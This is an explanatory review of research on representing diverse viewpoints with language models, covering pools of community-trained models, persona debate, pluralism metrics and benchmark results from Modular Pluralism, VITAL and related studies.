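# Combining community-specific models and multi-agent debate to represent diverse viewpoints

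## Why combine several models instead of asking one?

A large language model learns from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developers then train it further on human judgements of its answers, a stage called alignment. The result is the kind of assistant most people have used, a single model that gives a single answer. One answer is enough for a factual question, such as when a tax return is due. But people disagree on questions of value and policy, often for reasons that no further fact would settle, so some researchers have built systems that put such questions to several models and merge their replies.

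If a user asks a single assistant an open-ended question about whether a country should cut immigration, it will probably write a few balanced paragraphs. If it has to pick from the options of a survey, it may put nearly all its probability on one of them. In a pool of community models, each member is a language model trained further on the text of one community, such as conservative newspapers or a left-leaning forum, and each writes its own comment on immigration. An aggregator, which can be another language model or a formula, turns the comments into the answer that the user sees. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) is the main example of such a system. A debate among persona agents needs no further training. One model runs several times under different instructions, for example to speak as a farmer who hires seasonal labour or as a tenant in a crowded city. The agents read one another's answers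 and may revise their own over one or more rounds. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) draws such personas from respondents to an American election survey.

### Three things a pluralistic answer could be

Whether either arrangement improves on a single assistant depends on what the answer is meant to achieve. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims, and later work on pools of models largely uses the same names for them.

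Overton pluralism means giving the range of reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. On immigration, an Overton-pluralistic response would set out the arguments for reducing it, keeping it at present levels and increasing it. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, though, and deciding badly can produce false balance, where a fringe claim gets the same space as a well-supported one.

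Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from one requested viewpoint. If a user asks how a trade unionist would see the cuts, the response has to follow from a trade unionist's commitments. The same system must do equally well for a free-market economist. The danger is that the response will be a stereotype, especially when the label is broad.

Distributional pluralism means giving answers in the proportions in which a population holds them. Suppose a poll finds 50% for cuts, 30% for present levels and 20% for an increase. A distributionally pluralistic model, asked a hundred times, would favour cuts in about fifty of its replies. This is useful for a researcher who wants to pilot a survey, but less useful for a person seeking advice, because each reply shows only one view. The model would also repeat common opinions often, even harmful ones. Finally, this approach requires a target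 population, and it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should represent.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the aims can conflict. An assistant that answers every immigration question by surveying all sides does well by the Overton standard. But in a hundred replies it would say "it depends" every time, and hardly any poll of real people would show such uniform answers.

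### Measures and datasets

The usual measure of Overton pluralism is coverage, the share of a reference list of values or viewpoints that a response expresses. A textual-entailment model, which is a classifier that judges whether one passage implies another, checks the response against each item on the list. For example, it marks "fair pay for low-wage workers" as present if the response implies it. The lists come from *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), a collection of situations with the values, rights and duties that bear on each, which GPT-4 generated and human annotators of varied backgrounds then checked. Coverage doesn't measure how well a response explains each value, so a long answer that names ten in passing can score higher than a short one that explains four.

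Steerable pluralism can be measured by accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, as long as someone can define the correct answers. *Modular Pluralism* runs one such test on Value Kaleidoscope, where the model judges whether a value supports an action, opposes it, or could go either way, and another on OpinionQA. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The model scores a point when its most likely option matches the one the named group chose most often, so a group that splits 51 to 49 is treated as if it had one opinion.

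Distributional pluralism needs a comparison of whole distributions, and the measure that recurs is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Take two distributions P and Q over the same options and average them into a third, M. Compute how far each lies from M by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for P is the sum over the options of p × log(p/m). Then take the mean of the two results, and the square root of that:

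distance(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M) )

Suppose a model puts all its probability on the first of two options, (1, 0), while the target is an even split, (0.5, 0.5). M is then (0.75, 0.25). With base-2 logarithms, the divergence of the model from M is log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415, and that of the target is ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.208. Their mean is 0.311, and the square root of that is about 0.56, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. With natural logarithms the result is 0.46, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same base. The measure also ignores the order of the options, so it treats "agree strongly" as equally far from "agree" and "disagree strongly". Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance instead for that reason.

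In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the survey method beyond the United States with GlobalOpinionQA, which pairs 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey with each country's answers. One question is whether employers should put nationals before immigrants when jobs are scarce. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as the two widely used survey benchmarks for distributional alignment.

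MoralChoice, from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), is another kind of test. It has 687 scenarios in which one action is plainly better and 680 dilemmas in which both actions are bad, such as whether to drive away from a badly injured deer or kill it. *Modular Pluralism* sets the target at (1, 0) for the clear cases and (0.5, 0.5) for the dilemmas, so a model that is completely certain about the deer scores 0.56. The even split is more a convention than a fact about people, since it wasn't based on a poll. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which reuses the scenarios, notes that even in the dilemmas one action is closer to common sense.

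### What preference training does to disagreement

The problem with relying on a single model predates chatbots. Annotators who label text often disagree, but traditional classifiers learned only the majority's label, a result Ashkinaze and colleagues call "output collapse". An earlier response to this problem, jury learning, simulates individual annotators and lets the user choose the panel. Assistants have the same problem on a larger scale because of how developers align them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model.

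The reward model is trained on the answers and the verdicts, but not on who gave them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with such pooled data it ranks answers by Borda count, that is, by the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This ranking reflects how many people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of these users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority a little but harms the poorer students a great deal. If, to use invented figures, 80% of users each lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% each gain twenty, the average user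 gains 3.2 points, yet an answer that mentions the grant loses four comparisons in five.

Training the language model to maximise that score then suppresses minority views even more than averaging does. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works out what a fully optimised model does when a share p of raters prefers one of two answers. The reward model learns the odds p/(1−p), and optimisation raises those odds to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, with a starting model that gave both answers equal probability, an 80–20 split among raters becomes odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Even a 55–45 split over immigration would become roughly 88–12.

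That is a theoretical optimum, which a real training run may not reach. Some disagreement among raters is also noise, and a majority vote helps there. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues trained on, and much of that disagreement was probably accidental. Slocum and colleagues keep a single model but split the penalty into two parts, so that a developer can set the diversity of the answers separately. At one setting the optimum reproduces the raters' proportions, though a less diverse setting worked best in practice. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a single model, a small one trained to set out several perspectives by itself. A pool of models is therefore one of several possible remedies for the averaging problem.

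Measurements of real models mostly agree with the theory. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on OpinionQA and found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model with preference training, typically assigned more than 99% of the probability to one option. Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. It assigned a probability of 1.35% to "a strong economy", which 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians had chosen. The pattern was milder in the original MoralChoice study, where most of the 28 models were uncertain about the dilemmas, though some clearly leaned one way.

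Sorensen and colleagues ran a cleaner test by comparing the same models before and after alignment. The Jensen–Shannon distance from American answers on GlobalOpinionQA rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for LLaMA2-13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma-7B. For GPT-3 it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, and on a personality questionnaire the GPT-3 distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 pair because they could not confirm that one model was the base of the other. All these models date from early 2024 or before. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) and *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) both repeat the finding, but their evidence for survey answers comes from these same experiments, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

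*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) interprets the narrowing differently, arguing that alignment trades one kind of pluralism for another and loses little of value. The study sampled five answers to each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions from Llama 2 7B before and after alignment. The base model mostly took a side, in answers averaging 37 words, while the aligned model mostly presented both sides, in answers averaging 412. On 50 open-ended forum questions, GPT-4 rated most of what the base model mentioned and the aligned model left out as unhelpful. GPT-4 may not be the right judge of which missing views were worth keeping, since it also went through preference training, and two sides of a yes-or-no question fall well short of a full range of views. Still, the result weakens the case for combining models when the user only wants the arguments laid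 out, though the case is stronger when it matters how many people hold each view.

### Trained viewpoints and prompted ones

Community models and persona agents get their viewpoints from different sources. A community model gets its viewpoint from further training, in which a model predicts the next word, as it did when it first learned language, but on a narrower body of text. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. A model trained on years of one forum's posts can pick up the forum's arguments and tone without anyone having to describe them. This takes suitable text and some computing, and *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that the key assumption, that each community model represents its population well, is strong and hard to test.

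A persona prompt puts a description before the question without changing the model's weights. Adding a viewpoint takes only a sentence, but the answer depends on what the model already associates with that description. When Santurkar and colleagues prompted models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 American groups, most models moved somewhat closer to the group, but none of the gaps between well and badly represented groups disappeared. Prompting can also overshoot. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model about sex between unmarried adults, it chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would answer. Among actual Russians, about 31% chose that option and 42.1% chose "morally acceptable", which the model chose only 0.5% of the time when answering as a Russian. Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier,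 and neither compared prompting with a community-specific model, so they are evidence against prompting but don't show that training works better.

Pools also have practical advantages. *Modular Pluralism* works with a closed-weight large model, and the operator can add a community later without retraining anything else. But the communities' contributions still have to be merged. An aggregator that writes prose is usually an aligned model with the tendencies described above, and it can soften or drop what a community model wrote. A formula that averages probabilities avoids this, but somebody must set the community weights, which determine how much each community's answer counts. A pool therefore still averages, but its designer chooses the proportions, whereas nobody chose the million-to-one odds that come out of an 80–20 split. Outsiders can dispute the proportions if the designer publishes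 them.

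## How does a pool of community models produce one answer?

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng et al., 2024) used six small community models and a larger language model that combined their comments. The larger model combines them in one of three ways, depending on which of the three aims set out by Sorensen and colleagues the answer should meet. For an Overton-pluralistic answer, it summarises all six comments. For a steerable answer, it selects the comment that best fits the requested viewpoint. For a distributional answer, it answers the question six times, once per comment, and a formula averages the results.

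### Six models from one

All six community models start as copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with about seven billion weights, already trained to follow instructions. Feng and colleagues trained three of the copies on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news respectively, and the other three on Reddit posts with the same three leanings.

Training all seven billion weights six times would take a lot of compute, so the six community models were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction, called an adapter, to some of the model's weight matrices. If W is one of those matrices, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 correction to it needs only 65,536 numbers. The six models therefore share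 the original weights and differ only in their adapters.

The training was also light, with one pass through each model's text at a learning rate of one millionth. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and LoRA training often uses values a hundred times larger, so the six models may have stayed close to the assistant they started from. The example comments that Feng and colleagues published give some support to this. They asked the pool about taking down 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content, and about putting an injured animal out of its misery. Most of the comments read more like a careful assistant's reply than a partisan's post. For each question, one of the six comments uses the "on the one hand" and "on the other" template that Feng and colleagues criticise in prompted single models.

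### Summarise, select, or answer once per comment

Each community model responds to a question with a comment of at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words). If the models use random sampling, a second run on the same question may give different comments. The aggregator has to wait for the comments it needs, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* lists this kind of delay as a drawback of the approach.

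In the Overton mode, the aggregator receives the question together with all six comments, and an instruction to comment on the situation "with the help of the following passages". Written as a formula, with q for the question and m₁ to m₆ for the comments, this is

response = LLM(q | m₁, …, m₆)

In the 4chan example, one community model wrote that the site is private and its owners may remove what they like, another that a shutdown would violate free speech, and a third that it could drive users to more hidden places. The aggregator combined all three points into one paragraph, which doesn't show which community raised each point or how many did. The instruction doesn't require the aggregator to use every comment, and on average only about half of the comments left a recognisable trace in the answer.

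In the steerable mode the user names an attribute, which can be a value such as free speech or a group such as Republicans. The aggregator looks at the six comments, decides which of them best reflects the attribute, and writes its answer from that comment:

response = LLM(q | m, a), where m is the selected comment and a is the attribute

The attribute may not match any community in the pool. If a user asks for a Catholic view, the aggregator has to choose the closest of six political outlooks, and anything specifically Catholic in the answer will probably come from the aggregator's own training.

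The distributional mode is for questions with fixed options, such as survey questions. The aggregator answers the question once for each comment, given only that comment. Each run gives a probability for every option, so six comments produce six distributions.

### The weighted mixture

The six distributions become one by a weighted average:

d = Σ wᵢ dᵢ, with dᵢ = LLM(q | mᵢ) and Σ wᵢ = 1

Here dᵢ is the distribution that the aggregator gives after reading the comment of community i, and wᵢ is the community weight.

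Suppose a pool has three communities, A, B and C, and the question is whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. After reading A's comment the aggregator gives "agree" a probability of 0.8, after B's comment 0.5, and after C's comment 0.2. With equal weights the result is

d(agree) = ⅓ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.50

With equal weights, the system reports an even split. If A makes up half of the population, B 30% and C 20%, the same comments give 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.59, a majority for fewer immigrants. Feng and colleagues suggest basing the weights on population data, such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States, but they used equal weights of one sixth in their experiments.

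A mixture's probability can't fall outside the range of its members' probabilities, so no choice of weights for A, B and C would give 0.9, even if 90% of the real population agreed. The mixture also doesn't show how much of the disagreement is within communities and how much is between them. With equal weights, three communities at 0.5 give the same answer as three at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If the aggregator is nearly certain after every comment, as aligned models often are, the mixture works like a vote. Four comments that lead it to "agree" and two that lead it to "disagree" give about 0.67.

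Each community model contributes only a written argument, and dᵢ is the aggregator's distribution over answers after reading that argument, not the community model's own opinion. If the aggregator's own leaning outweighs the arguments, the six distributions will be nearly the same, and the mixture will be close to what the aggregator would have answered alone.

### Why one mode needs token probabilities

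*Modular Pluralism* is meant to work with a black-box model, which the operator can use through a company's service without access to its weights. The Overton and steerable modes can use such a model because the models exchange only text. The aggregator receives the comments and returns its choice and final answer.

The distributional mode uses the probability of each possible answer. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, the distribution dᵢ consists of the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B" and "C" at the point where the model answers. The method assumes that the provider discloses these probabilities, because a service that returns only text could return "A" whether its probability was 51% or 99%. The method doesn't need token probabilities from the community models, which only write comments.

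An operator without this access could ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 100 answers per comment, the standard error is five percentage points for a probability near 0.5, and a pool of six models needs 600 requests per survey question.

### The comparison systems

Feng and colleagues compared the pool with three simpler arrangements of the same large model. The plain baseline is the model on its own. The prompted baseline adds an instruction to reflect diverse values and perspectives in the response. In the routed baseline, the large model reads the question and a description of each community model, chooses the one that seems most suitable, and answers with the help of that model's comment. Feng and colleagues call this a mixture of experts, though the term more often refers to routing between parts of a single network. The routed baseline resembles the pool's steerable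 mode, except that the large model makes its choice before any community model has written anything.

They ran all four arrangements on six large language models, each in a base and an aligned version: LLaMA2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion weights), LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo, with davinci-002 as its presumed base version). All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones.

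In the survey tests, only the prompted baseline and the pool received a line such as "You are from the country of Nigeria". The plain and routed versions had to match a country's or a group's answers without that instruction, so the prompted baseline is the fairer comparison for the pool, even where the plain model scores higher.

A more serious gap in the design is the lack of a baseline that supplies six comments from the original Mistral model, without community training. The pool's aggregator has six extra passages to draw on, while the routed baseline has one and the others have none. These tests therefore cannot separate the effect of community training from the effect of having six extra drafts.

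For aligned ChatGPT, the main results of *Modular Pluralism* were as follows.

| Test | Plain | Prompted | Routed | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of listed values (Value Kaleidoscope) | 19.3% | 17.0% | 13.9% | 29.0% |
| Value steering, three-way accuracy (Value Kaleidoscope) | 60.0% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 73.0% |
| Group steering, accuracy (OpinionQA) | 53.1% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 56.4% |
| Distance from national surveys, lower is better (GlobalOpinionQA) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

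The pool did best in every row. Routing to one community did worse than the plain model in the first three rows, perhaps because a single comment from a small model narrows the answer without adding much information that ChatGPT lacked. With the weaker LLaMA2-13B, routing raised value-steering accuracy from 21.0% to 35.0%, so one comment can help when the large model is weaker.

### A large relative gain in coverage from a low base

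The coverage test used 3,132 situations from Value Kaleidoscope. For each value listed for a situation, the entailment model compared every sentence of the response with the dataset's short explanation of how that value relates to the situation. The value counted as covered if at least one sentence matched.

Feng and colleagues report that the pool improved coverage by an average of 68.5% in relative terms. With ChatGPT, coverage rose from 19.3% to 29.0%, a relative gain of 50% but an absolute gain of less than ten percentage points. If a situation has ten listed values, the plain model expresses about two of them and the pool about three. With aligned LLaMA2-13B, coverage rose from 17.1% to 29.4%, a relative gain of 72% that also leaves about seven values in ten unexpressed.

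The results for the other aligned models vary more. With LLaMA3-8B as the aggregator, the pool reached 38.8%, against 31.1% for prompting. With LLaMA2-7B it reached 15.0%, slightly below the plain model's 16.8%. (One table in the paper lists this 15.0% under LLaMA2-13B, but two other tables show that it belongs to the 7B model.) With LLaMA2-70B, which Feng and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data, coverage rose from 19.3% to 36.3%. Within the LLaMA2 family, the pool helped the larger aggregators but not the smallest. Combining six passages into one answer may be too hard for a small model.

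How low the coverage looks depends partly on the classifier. The figures above come from an entailment model built for checking facts. When Feng and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT test with a different one, WANLI, the pool's coverage was 54.9%, against 24.7% for the plain model, 16.7% for prompting and 27.3% for routing. The pool led with both classifiers, so its lead is more trustworthy than any estimate of the share of values it covers.

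Another of their conclusions reverses when the classifier changes. With the fact-checking classifier, the pool covered more values when the aggregator was aligned ChatGPT (29.0%) than when it was the base model (22.8%). Feng and colleagues attribute this to the aligned model's greater skill at following instructions. With WANLI, however, the pool covered more values with the base model (64.5%) than with the aligned one (54.9%).

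Coverage also takes no account of what else a response contains. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore pairs it with a second quantity, validity. If M is the set of views in the response and H the set of views that people actually support, then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H| and validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Suppose people support ten views on a question. A response that gives three of them and one that nobody holds has 30% coverage and 75% validity. A response that gives five of them and fifteen that nobody holds has 50% coverage but 25% validity. The Value Kaleidoscope test would score the second response higher, even though it is worse. A pool that passes along more material has more chances to match the list and more chances to add unsupported views, but the test counts only the matches.

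Human judgement is a partial check on this, since people can notice when extra material is irrelevant. Five annotators compared 100 pairs of ChatGPT responses and chose the one in each pair that better reflected pluralistic values, with ties allowed. The pool's response won 62.9% of the comparisons with the prompted baseline, tied 20.0% and lost 17.1%. It won 70.0% of the comparisons with the plain model and lost 6.7%. The 100 pairs seem to be divided among the three baselines, and the percentages for prompting would fit 22 wins, 7 ties and 6 losses in 35 pairs. That is a small sample, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

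The five annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, so the annotators agreed fairly often but differed on many pairs. GPT-4 judged 600 pairs and gave the pool a smaller lead over prompting, with the pool winning 46.0%, tying 24.5% and losing 29.5%. On health questions, *VITAL* (2025) later found that prompting outperformed the pool.

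### Steering toward a value or a group

In three-way value steering with aligned ChatGPT, the pool beat prompting by 7.1 points. But in a simpler test without the cases where a value could go either way, the pool was 85.5% accurate and prompting was 85.1% accurate. The pool's advantage therefore seems to be mostly in recognising when a value could count on both sides. This may be because the community models' comments are often two-sided, so the selected comment makes the aggregator more likely to answer "either".

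Plain LLaMA2-13B had the lowest accuracy in this test and the largest relative gain from the pool. On its own it was right in 21.0% of cases, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. The pool raised its accuracy to 52.2%, a relative gain of about 149%, but this was still well below plain ChatGPT.

On OpinionQA, the pool reached 56.4% accuracy with aligned ChatGPT, compared with 53.1% for the plain model and 48.9% for the prompted baseline, even though the baseline's prompt named the group. The gain over the plain model was larger for political parties (8.3 points, from 45.7% to 54.0%) than for religious groups (1.3 points, from 54.6% to 55.9%). We would expect this difference if the community models matter, because their training texts differ by political leaning and not by religion. It is also some of the better evidence in the study that the gain doesn't come only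 from having extra passages to read.

### Matching a population, or just becoming less certain

Feng and colleagues tested the distributional mode on MoralChoice and GlobalOpinionQA. On MoralChoice's dilemmas, where the target is an even split, aligned Gemma-7B alone had a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.459 from the target. If they used natural logarithms, a completely certain model would have almost exactly the same score. The pool reduced the distance to 0.354. On the clear cases, where certainty is correct, the distance was below 0.01 with and without the pool.

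Feng and colleagues attribute this to the community models' comments, which conflict on the dilemmas and push the aggregator toward different actions, but agree on the clear cases. On this account, the average moves toward the middle only on the dilemmas, as it should. The effect is modest. For LLaMA3-8B, the distance on dilemmas fell from 0.393 to 0.329, but the distance on clear cases got slightly worse, rising from 0.012 to 0.024.

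On GlobalOpinionQA, the pool with aligned ChatGPT reduced the average distance from national survey answers to 0.316, from 0.435 for the plain model and 0.390 for the prompted one. This result is harder to interpret because an overconfident model can get closer to a survey just by becoming less certain. For example, 60% of a country might choose an option to which the model gives a probability of 0%. If six runs with different comments give that option an average of 30%, the model's distribution is closer to the survey, but most of its probability is still on other options.

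The pool made ChatGPT less certain. Entropy, which is 0 when all the probability lies on one option and rises as it spreads out, went up from 0.40 to 0.71 on OpinionQA. Feng and colleagues reply that the base model's entropy hardly changed with the pool (1.07 without and 1.06 with), yet its distance from the national surveys fell from 0.360 to 0.274. That is a good argument that the base model's improvement didn't come from higher entropy, although the entropies and distances come from different datasets. It remains unclear whether the pool helps ChatGPT, the aligned model, only by making it less certain. A useful comparison would have been ChatGPT without the pool, with its probabilities evened out to the same entropy.

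With the pool, the base model (0.274) also came closer to the surveys than the aligned model did. An operator who only wants to predict survey answers would therefore do better with a base model, but an operator who also wants readable summaries has a reason to prefer an aligned model.

The pool used the same six communities, equally weighted, for every country. Their texts are mostly American and Western, and only the line naming the country indicated that the aggregator should answer as a Nigerian rather than an American. Averaged over the models, the improvement was largest for the United States, at 25.8%, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3%. With the base version of LLaMA2-13B, the pool worsened the distance for Nigeria from 0.274 for the plain model to 0.296. Feng and colleagues then trained further community models on texts about other cultures.

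## Does a pool cover more viewpoints than one well-prompted model?

Feng and colleagues found that their pool covered more values than a single model prompted to reflect diverse perspectives. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues found the opposite when they gave the same six community models questions about health. For each of the eight aligned main models they tried, the prompted model covered more values than the pool.

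The two studies are otherwise similar. VITAL's coverage test has 1,649 situations, each with about seven listed values, such as refusing a vaccination or donating a kidney. It scores the answers with the same fact-checking entailment model, and its prompted baseline adds a single sentence to the question. A language model selected the situations from existing datasets. Human annotators checked a tenth of the whole collection and judged 80% of that sample to be about health.

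The table gives the coverage for each aligned model, with the average number of sentences per answer in brackets.

| Main model | Plain | Prompted | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8% (11.4) | 22.9% (11.3) | 15.4% (7.1) |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6% (16.8) | 40.6% (17.9) | 22.2% (9.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% (13.8) | 34.4% (12.6) | 22.3% (10.0) |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9% (11.8) | 27.4% (13.1) | 24.5% (10.7) |
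| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4% (13.6) | 33.0% (15.3) | 14.8% (6.7) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3% (13.3) | 29.4% (12.7) | 25.1% (9.6) |
| LLaMA2-70B | 20.8% (11.6) | 23.7% (11.3) | 18.3% (9.8) |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% (9.2) | 32.2% (11.6) | 18.1% (5.2) |

Averaged over the eight models, prompting covered 30.5% of the listed values, the plain model 26.1% and the pool 20.1%.

In Shetty and colleagues' results, the pool covered more than the plain version of three models, although they write that the plain and prompted models both beat the pool in every case, with or without alignment. One exception was aligned LLaMA3-8B. Among the base models, the pool beat both the plain and prompted versions of LLaMA3-8B (20.0% against 13.2% and 16.0%) and of davinci-002, the presumed base of ChatGPT (18.5% against 12.7% and 17.4%). In their plain versions, these three were the lowest-scoring aligned model and the two lowest-scoring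 base models, so a pool may still help a model that covers very little by itself.

Human annotators and GPT-4 also compared pairs of ChatGPT answers to 100 situations. In both sets of judgments, prompting did better against the pool than any other method, though GPT-4's judgments were less favorable to the pool than the humans' were.

The pool did better when the aim was to match a target distribution. On moral scenarios about health, which include clear cases as well as dilemmas, it came closer to the target than the plain aligned model did for all eight models, and closer than the prompted model for four. When the aim was to steer toward a named value, the pool beat prompting with four of the eight aligned models, but with ChatGPT its accuracy was 47.0%, against 69.8% for prompting.

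### Where the values go missing

Coverage may be low because the community models' comments leave out relevant values. These models were trained on political news and Reddit posts, so they may know too little about health. Alternatively, the comments may include the values, but the aggregator may drop them.

Shetty and colleagues looked at individual answers and attributed the missing viewpoints to the comments. When the situation was donating a kidney when the donor has only one, the pool's answer left out autonomy and religious belief. None of the six comments had mentioned either, so better summarising by the aggregator would not have added them. When the situation was taking narcotics for severe pain, the pool's answer left out religious and cultural objections to such drugs.

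However, their own count suggests that the aggregator matters more. They ran the entailment model on the comments themselves and found that the six together covered 47.8% of the listed values, while the final answers of the aligned models covered between 14.8% and 25.1%. The comments miss about half of the values, and the aggregator then loses roughly half to two-thirds of the rest. The best of the eight prompted models covered 40.6%, so a pool whose answer kept every value in its comments would have beaten all of them. Shetty and colleagues think that the aggregator favours comments in certain positions in its input.

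That comparison somewhat favors the comments, because six comments contain many more sentences than one answer, and each sentence is another chance to match a value. Part of the loss therefore comes from keeping the answer short, but users don't want to read six comments in full.

The effect of lacking health text is harder to judge, because nobody has run the test with community models trained on health forums or medical news. Experiments with other models give some indirect evidence. When Shetty and colleagues replaced the political community models with ones trained on texts from different continents, coverage rose only slightly, from 15.2% to 17.6% with LLaMA2-7B and from 22.4% to 22.5% with Gemma-7B. When they used a LLaMA2-7B specialised in mental health as the aggregator, the pool's coverage fell from 15.2% to 12.0%, although the specialised model did better than the ordinary one when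 each answered alone.

In the third substitution, Shetty and colleagues wrote 60 health-related roles, such as a patient or a community health worker, and had GPT-4o choose six for each situation. Mistral-7B, without any community training, then wrote a comment in each role. Six roles covered 44.2% of the values and ten covered 49.4%, compared with 47.8% for the trained community models. This comes close to the control that *Modular Pluralism* lacked. At least on health questions, most of what the comments contribute doesn't depend on community training. Health-specific roles didn't raise coverage much either, but a role prompt adds no medical knowledge, so better training text might still help.

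*PERSPECTRA* measures some of the skills an aggregator needs. It uses 762 short arguments for and against 100 controversial claims from the debate site Kialo. GPT-4o rewrote each argument five times in the style of Reddit comments. In one task, a model must count the distinct opinions in a paragraph that mixes several of these rewritten arguments. GPT-4o gave the exact number in 29.2% of cases, the best model (QwQ-32B) in 36.2%, and humans in 44.0%. On the 47 paragraphs that all twelve models got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high, usually because a model counted two wordings of one opinion as two opinions. An aggregator that does this would repeat a point and leave less space for other views.

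In a second task, the model matches a rewritten argument to its source. GPT-4o chose the right source in 74.8% of cases and at least the right side of the debate in 81.2%. Many errors came from overlapping arguments, for example the claims that trophy hunting pays for conservation and that it benefits local communities. A summariser could easily merge these two and lose a distinct reason. In the third task, the model decides which side a mixed paragraph favours. All the models failed on 34 paragraphs, 20 of which contained arguments that concede a point and then rebut it. Two-sided comments from community models can have this structure too.

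PERSPECTRA suggests that merging six comments is difficult even for models much stronger than LLaMA2-7B. But it doesn't test whether a model can produce a range of views, and its counting task is hard to score fairly because humans fail it more than half the time.

### Longer answers score higher

In the VITAL results, the pool's answers were shorter than the prompted ones with every aligned model. ChatGPT wrote 5.2 sentences on average with the pool and 11.6 with the prompt. A value counts as covered if a single sentence matches it, so longer answers have an advantage. An aggregator may also pack several arguments into one sentence, which makes each harder for the entailment model to detect. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

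If we divide coverage by the number of sentences, the pool scores higher than prompting with six of the eight models. With ChatGPT, it covers about 3.5% of the values per sentence, against 2.8% for prompting. This overcorrects for length, because the first few sentences of any answer cover the most obvious values and later ones add less. Still, we can't tell from the study whether the pool finds fewer views or just writes less. Asking for answers of equal length would have been a simple remedy.

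A user who reads the prompted model's longer answer still sees more values, and getting that answer takes only one extra sentence in the prompt. An operator could also tell the aggregator to write more, but nobody seems to have reported what happens then.

### Roles written for each question

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained community models with persona agents in a system called EthosAgents. For each situation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes six new, contrasting personas, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. One example is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective wellbeing, reasons as a utilitarian and speaks for the public health system. Qwen2.5-7B then writes a comment of about 180 words for each persona, and the main model summarises the six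 comments as in the original pool. No model needs further training, but three different models may contribute to one answer.

With each of the study's seven main models, EthosAgents covered more values than the pool. The gain was large with Qwen2.5-7B, from 22.3% to 44.3%, and small with LLaMA3-8B, from 24.5% to 25.4%. ChatGPT reached 21.1% with EthosAgents, still below its plain score of 26.7%.

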